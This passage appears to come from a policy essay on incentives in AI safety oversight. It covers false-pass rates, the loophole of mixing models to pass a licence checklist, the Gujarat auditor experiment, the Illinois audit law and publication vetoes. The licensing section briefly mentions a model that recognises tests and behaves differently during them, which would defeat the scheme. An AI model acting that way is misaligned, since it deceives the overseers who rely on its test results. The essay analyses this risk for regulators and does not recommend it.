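One serious weakness of the rule for AI is that nobody knows the false-pass rate, which is the share of unsafe models that pass the test. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, an overseer would need to test about 3,000 models known to be unsafe and see all of them fail, but no such collection of models exists.

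Bates and colleagues also assume that the company knows whether its product is bad. Suppose the chatbot's developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that its model is safe. A safe model would pass 90% of the time, so the expected revenue from that chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $9 million. The developer will therefore pay $1 million to apply even if unsafe models never pass. AI developers are usually far more optimistic than that about their own models. A strict test is still worth having because it stops most unsafe models that developers submit, but an overseer can't assume that developers who apply have safe products.

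#### The extension to AI regulation

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI companies that a regulator can test only from outside. The company pays an entry fee and chooses from a set of licences, each of which sets the highest price it may charge given each possible test result. The scheme is meant to keep out companies whose products break the rules, because they can't expect to recover the fee, while letting every company that complies expect a profit.

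Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if a random mixture of two products that break the rule also breaks it. The condition fails if, for example, a regulator requires chatbots to refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests. Suppose one model refuses 100% of the first and 82% of the second, and another does the reverse. Neither model complies, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 91% of both kinds and therefore complies.

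From outside, this company looks the same as one with a single model that refuses 91% of each, so the regulator has to admit both or exclude both. The mixture complies with the purpose of the rule if the regulator cares about the overall refusal rate, but it is a loophole if the regulator wants each model to be safe.

This is a problem for any checklist that a product must pass in full, including many safety frameworks. Testing each model separately would close the loophole, but the regulator would need inside information to know which model answered. Singh and colleagues tried their licences on requirements about fairness and misleading correlations in data, where a regulator can measure failures directly. They also assume that a company's test results reflect how its product behaves, so a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them would defeat the scheme.

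### Who decides when testing stops?

A developer that controls the length of testing can stop when the results look favorable. With a conventional 5% test, a researcher who checks the data at five points and stops at the first positive result gets a false positive about 14% of the time. The running score above avoids this problem. An unsafe model's chance of ever getting four passes ahead is (1/9)⁴, or about 0.015%, however long the developer tests.

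Regulators who do the arithmetic correctly still have to decide who controls when testing stops. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that gathers evidence gradually, at its own expense, to persuade a regulator. Suppose the developer chooses when to stop, each result shifts opinion only slightly, and testing costs almost nothing. If the regulator approves at 50% confidence that a system is safe, the developer stops as soon as confidence reaches 50%. Half of the approved systems are then unsafe, the same share as when a developer designs the test.

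An overseer who commits in advance to a bar of 95% makes the developer keep testing. But the developer pays for the extra tests and may give up on a safe product if the bar is too high. Henry and Ottaviani find that leaving control with the company is best for society when evidence is costly enough to gather. Otherwise, it is better for the regulator to keep some control.

Most automated tests of AI models are cheap compared with what a release is worth, which is a reason for overseers to fix the number of runs and the standard beforehand. A trial in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory, with or without a chatbot, is slower and more expensive, so a developer told to run five might run none.

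### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of these rules need somebody to check the developer's results, and that person has incentives too. The best evidence on how to improve those incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative for two years with 473 factories, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes together:

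- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A second team went back to measure a random sample of the same chimneys and outlets.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The second team's measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't.

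Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the false readings did not come from poor equipment or a lack of skill. Factories audited under the new rules also cut their pollution.

Because the experiment tested the changes together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might see much less improvement. Pollution is also easier to check than most claims about AI. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

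### Experts who take a side

Reviewers can favour whoever hired them even when their pay doesn't depend on their answer. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them read the same case files, but the researchers led some, chosen at random, to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

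Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was more than half a standard deviation for most files on a test that relies heavily on the scorer's judgement, and smaller on a more mechanical test. Not every expert showed the bias, but a short meeting with one side was enough to shift the average score.

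This result qualifies the lesson from Gujarat, because a fixed fee removes the reward for a lenient answer but not the reviewer's loyalty to whoever asked for the review. That loyalty is probably most likely to sway an AI company's reviewers when they judge whether a danger is "low" or "very low", and least likely to when they count excluded runs.

Reviewers can also be biased against the company. A reviewer hired by a critic, or told to prove that a system is unsafe, may exaggerate its faults as sincerely as the company's own reviewer plays them down. An overseer could commission one reviewer for each side and look at where they differ. For narrower questions, such as whether a grader marked a set of answers correctly, the reviewer doesn't need to know which developer built the model or who is paying for the review.

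### Who chooses, pays and checks the AI auditor?

Illinois requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. The table compares the Illinois requirement with the accord and with Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
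|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Rarely anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | A second team, on a random sample |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | Nobody in particular |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Nobody in particular |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains useful safeguards for audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the result. The audit covers the section of the law that bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk,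 so an auditor would arguably have to check some of the claims in a developer's safety case.

But the developer still hires the auditor every year. Although it can't pay more for a favourable report, it can hire a different auditor the next year if it doesn't like the result. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure before the experiment.

A developer might also skip the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, list this among the violations punishable by up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company that expected a damaging report, the fine could be cheaper, although readers would learn a good deal from its skipping a compulsory audit.

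Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat model by building on a power it already has. Its emergency management agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, according to Levi and colleagues. If the legislature agreed, the agency could use a similar fee to pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to developers itself.

Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and there are few of them. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that no licence, registry or disciplinary board exists for this work. The Illinois law requires only that auditors demonstrate competence, follow generally accepted auditing standards and share no financial interest with the developer. Experts also take jobs with developers and regulators. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined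 Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the Californian office that receives developers' incident reports.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. One of her examples is an evaluator that helped to design the controls it is now judging. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord's text does leave the gap she describes.

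Second checks may be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Suppose an auditor reports on 50 of a developer's tests and softens five of the findings. If a second team repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of those five. The auditor doesn't know which ten the team will pick, so it has a reason to be careful with all 50. The second team has to use the same model and conditions, because otherwise its results could differ from the auditor's even if the auditor reported honestly.

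#### Publication vetoes

Even when a reviewer is free to reach any conclusion, the developer may be able to block its publication. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, Anthropic had a general veto over publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, even though METR found the company's evidence inadequate. METR aims to end such vetoes in future work.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critical review appear. But published reviews can't show how often companies block one. Suppose 40 of every 100 reviews are unfavourable and companies block half of those. Readers see 60 favourable reviews and 20 unfavourable ones, so they think 25% are unfavourable instead of 40%. Even an unused veto can lead a reviewer to tone down a draft to avoid being blocked. Nothing shows that METR did this, and its harsh verdict suggests it didn't, but readers can't check.

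Letting the company remove specific passages from a review, for stated reasons, is enough to protect hazardous details and trade secrets. A general veto would also let it suppress criticism that contains neither.

Illinois has the narrower rule on redactions. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report and a copy with any redactions within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe what it removed as far as those concerns allow. However, the developer decides what to redact, and the state also receives the redacted copy. An overseer could ask the auditor to add a sentence on whether the removed text affects the audit's conclusions.

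### Would strict rules make developers publish less?

Developers may respond to penalties for mistakes by saying less. Suppose an honest risk report contains 200 factual claims, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a material mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With only 20 such claims, it is about 10%. If the law punished every mistake, a careful lawyer would recommend the shorter report, and readers would lose 180 claims that were nearly all true.

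There is some evidence from the stock market that penalties make companies publish less. In 1995, the US Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts afterwards. The market was also booming at the time, which may explain part of the increase. We don't know whether penalties have made AI developers publish less, because the state laws are too new.

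The objection applies mainly to penalties for honest mistakes in voluntary documents. The good-faith exemptions in California and Illinois reduce that risk. Legislators can also require developers to disclose the most useful facts, so that withholding them is no safer than misreporting them. The number of test runs, the number excluded and the date of each threshold would be good candidates. A developer could still decline to publish a long argument, but it would have to disclose these facts.

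Reading a safety case harshly affects disclosure differently from fining the developer. An overseer who refuses to approve a system because evidence is missing gives the developer a reason to publish more, if that evidence would help its case. An overseer who marks a safety case down only for the problems the developer admits does not give it that reason.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a low safety standard for the second company alone, the first can invest less in safety and leave the second to make up the difference, and the final product may be less safe than with no regulation. Standards for both companies can avoid this and may leave both better off. The model concerns how much companies invest in safety,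 not how honestly they report it. But a developer that expects an auditor to find its mistakes may similarly look less hard for them, which is dangerous if the audit is superficial.

US aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes, while those who hide them can still be punished. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential system within ten days, as long as no crime or accident was involved. NASA runs the system, so pilots don't report directly to the agency that could punish them.

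A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a developer that corrected a misleading safety case before anyone else found the problem. If the developer has already gained from the misleading case, owning up is worthwhile only if the reduced penalty is less than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a 10% chance of detection, the reduced penalty would have to be below $50 million if the full penalty were $500 million, and below $100,000 if it were $1 million, California's maximum.
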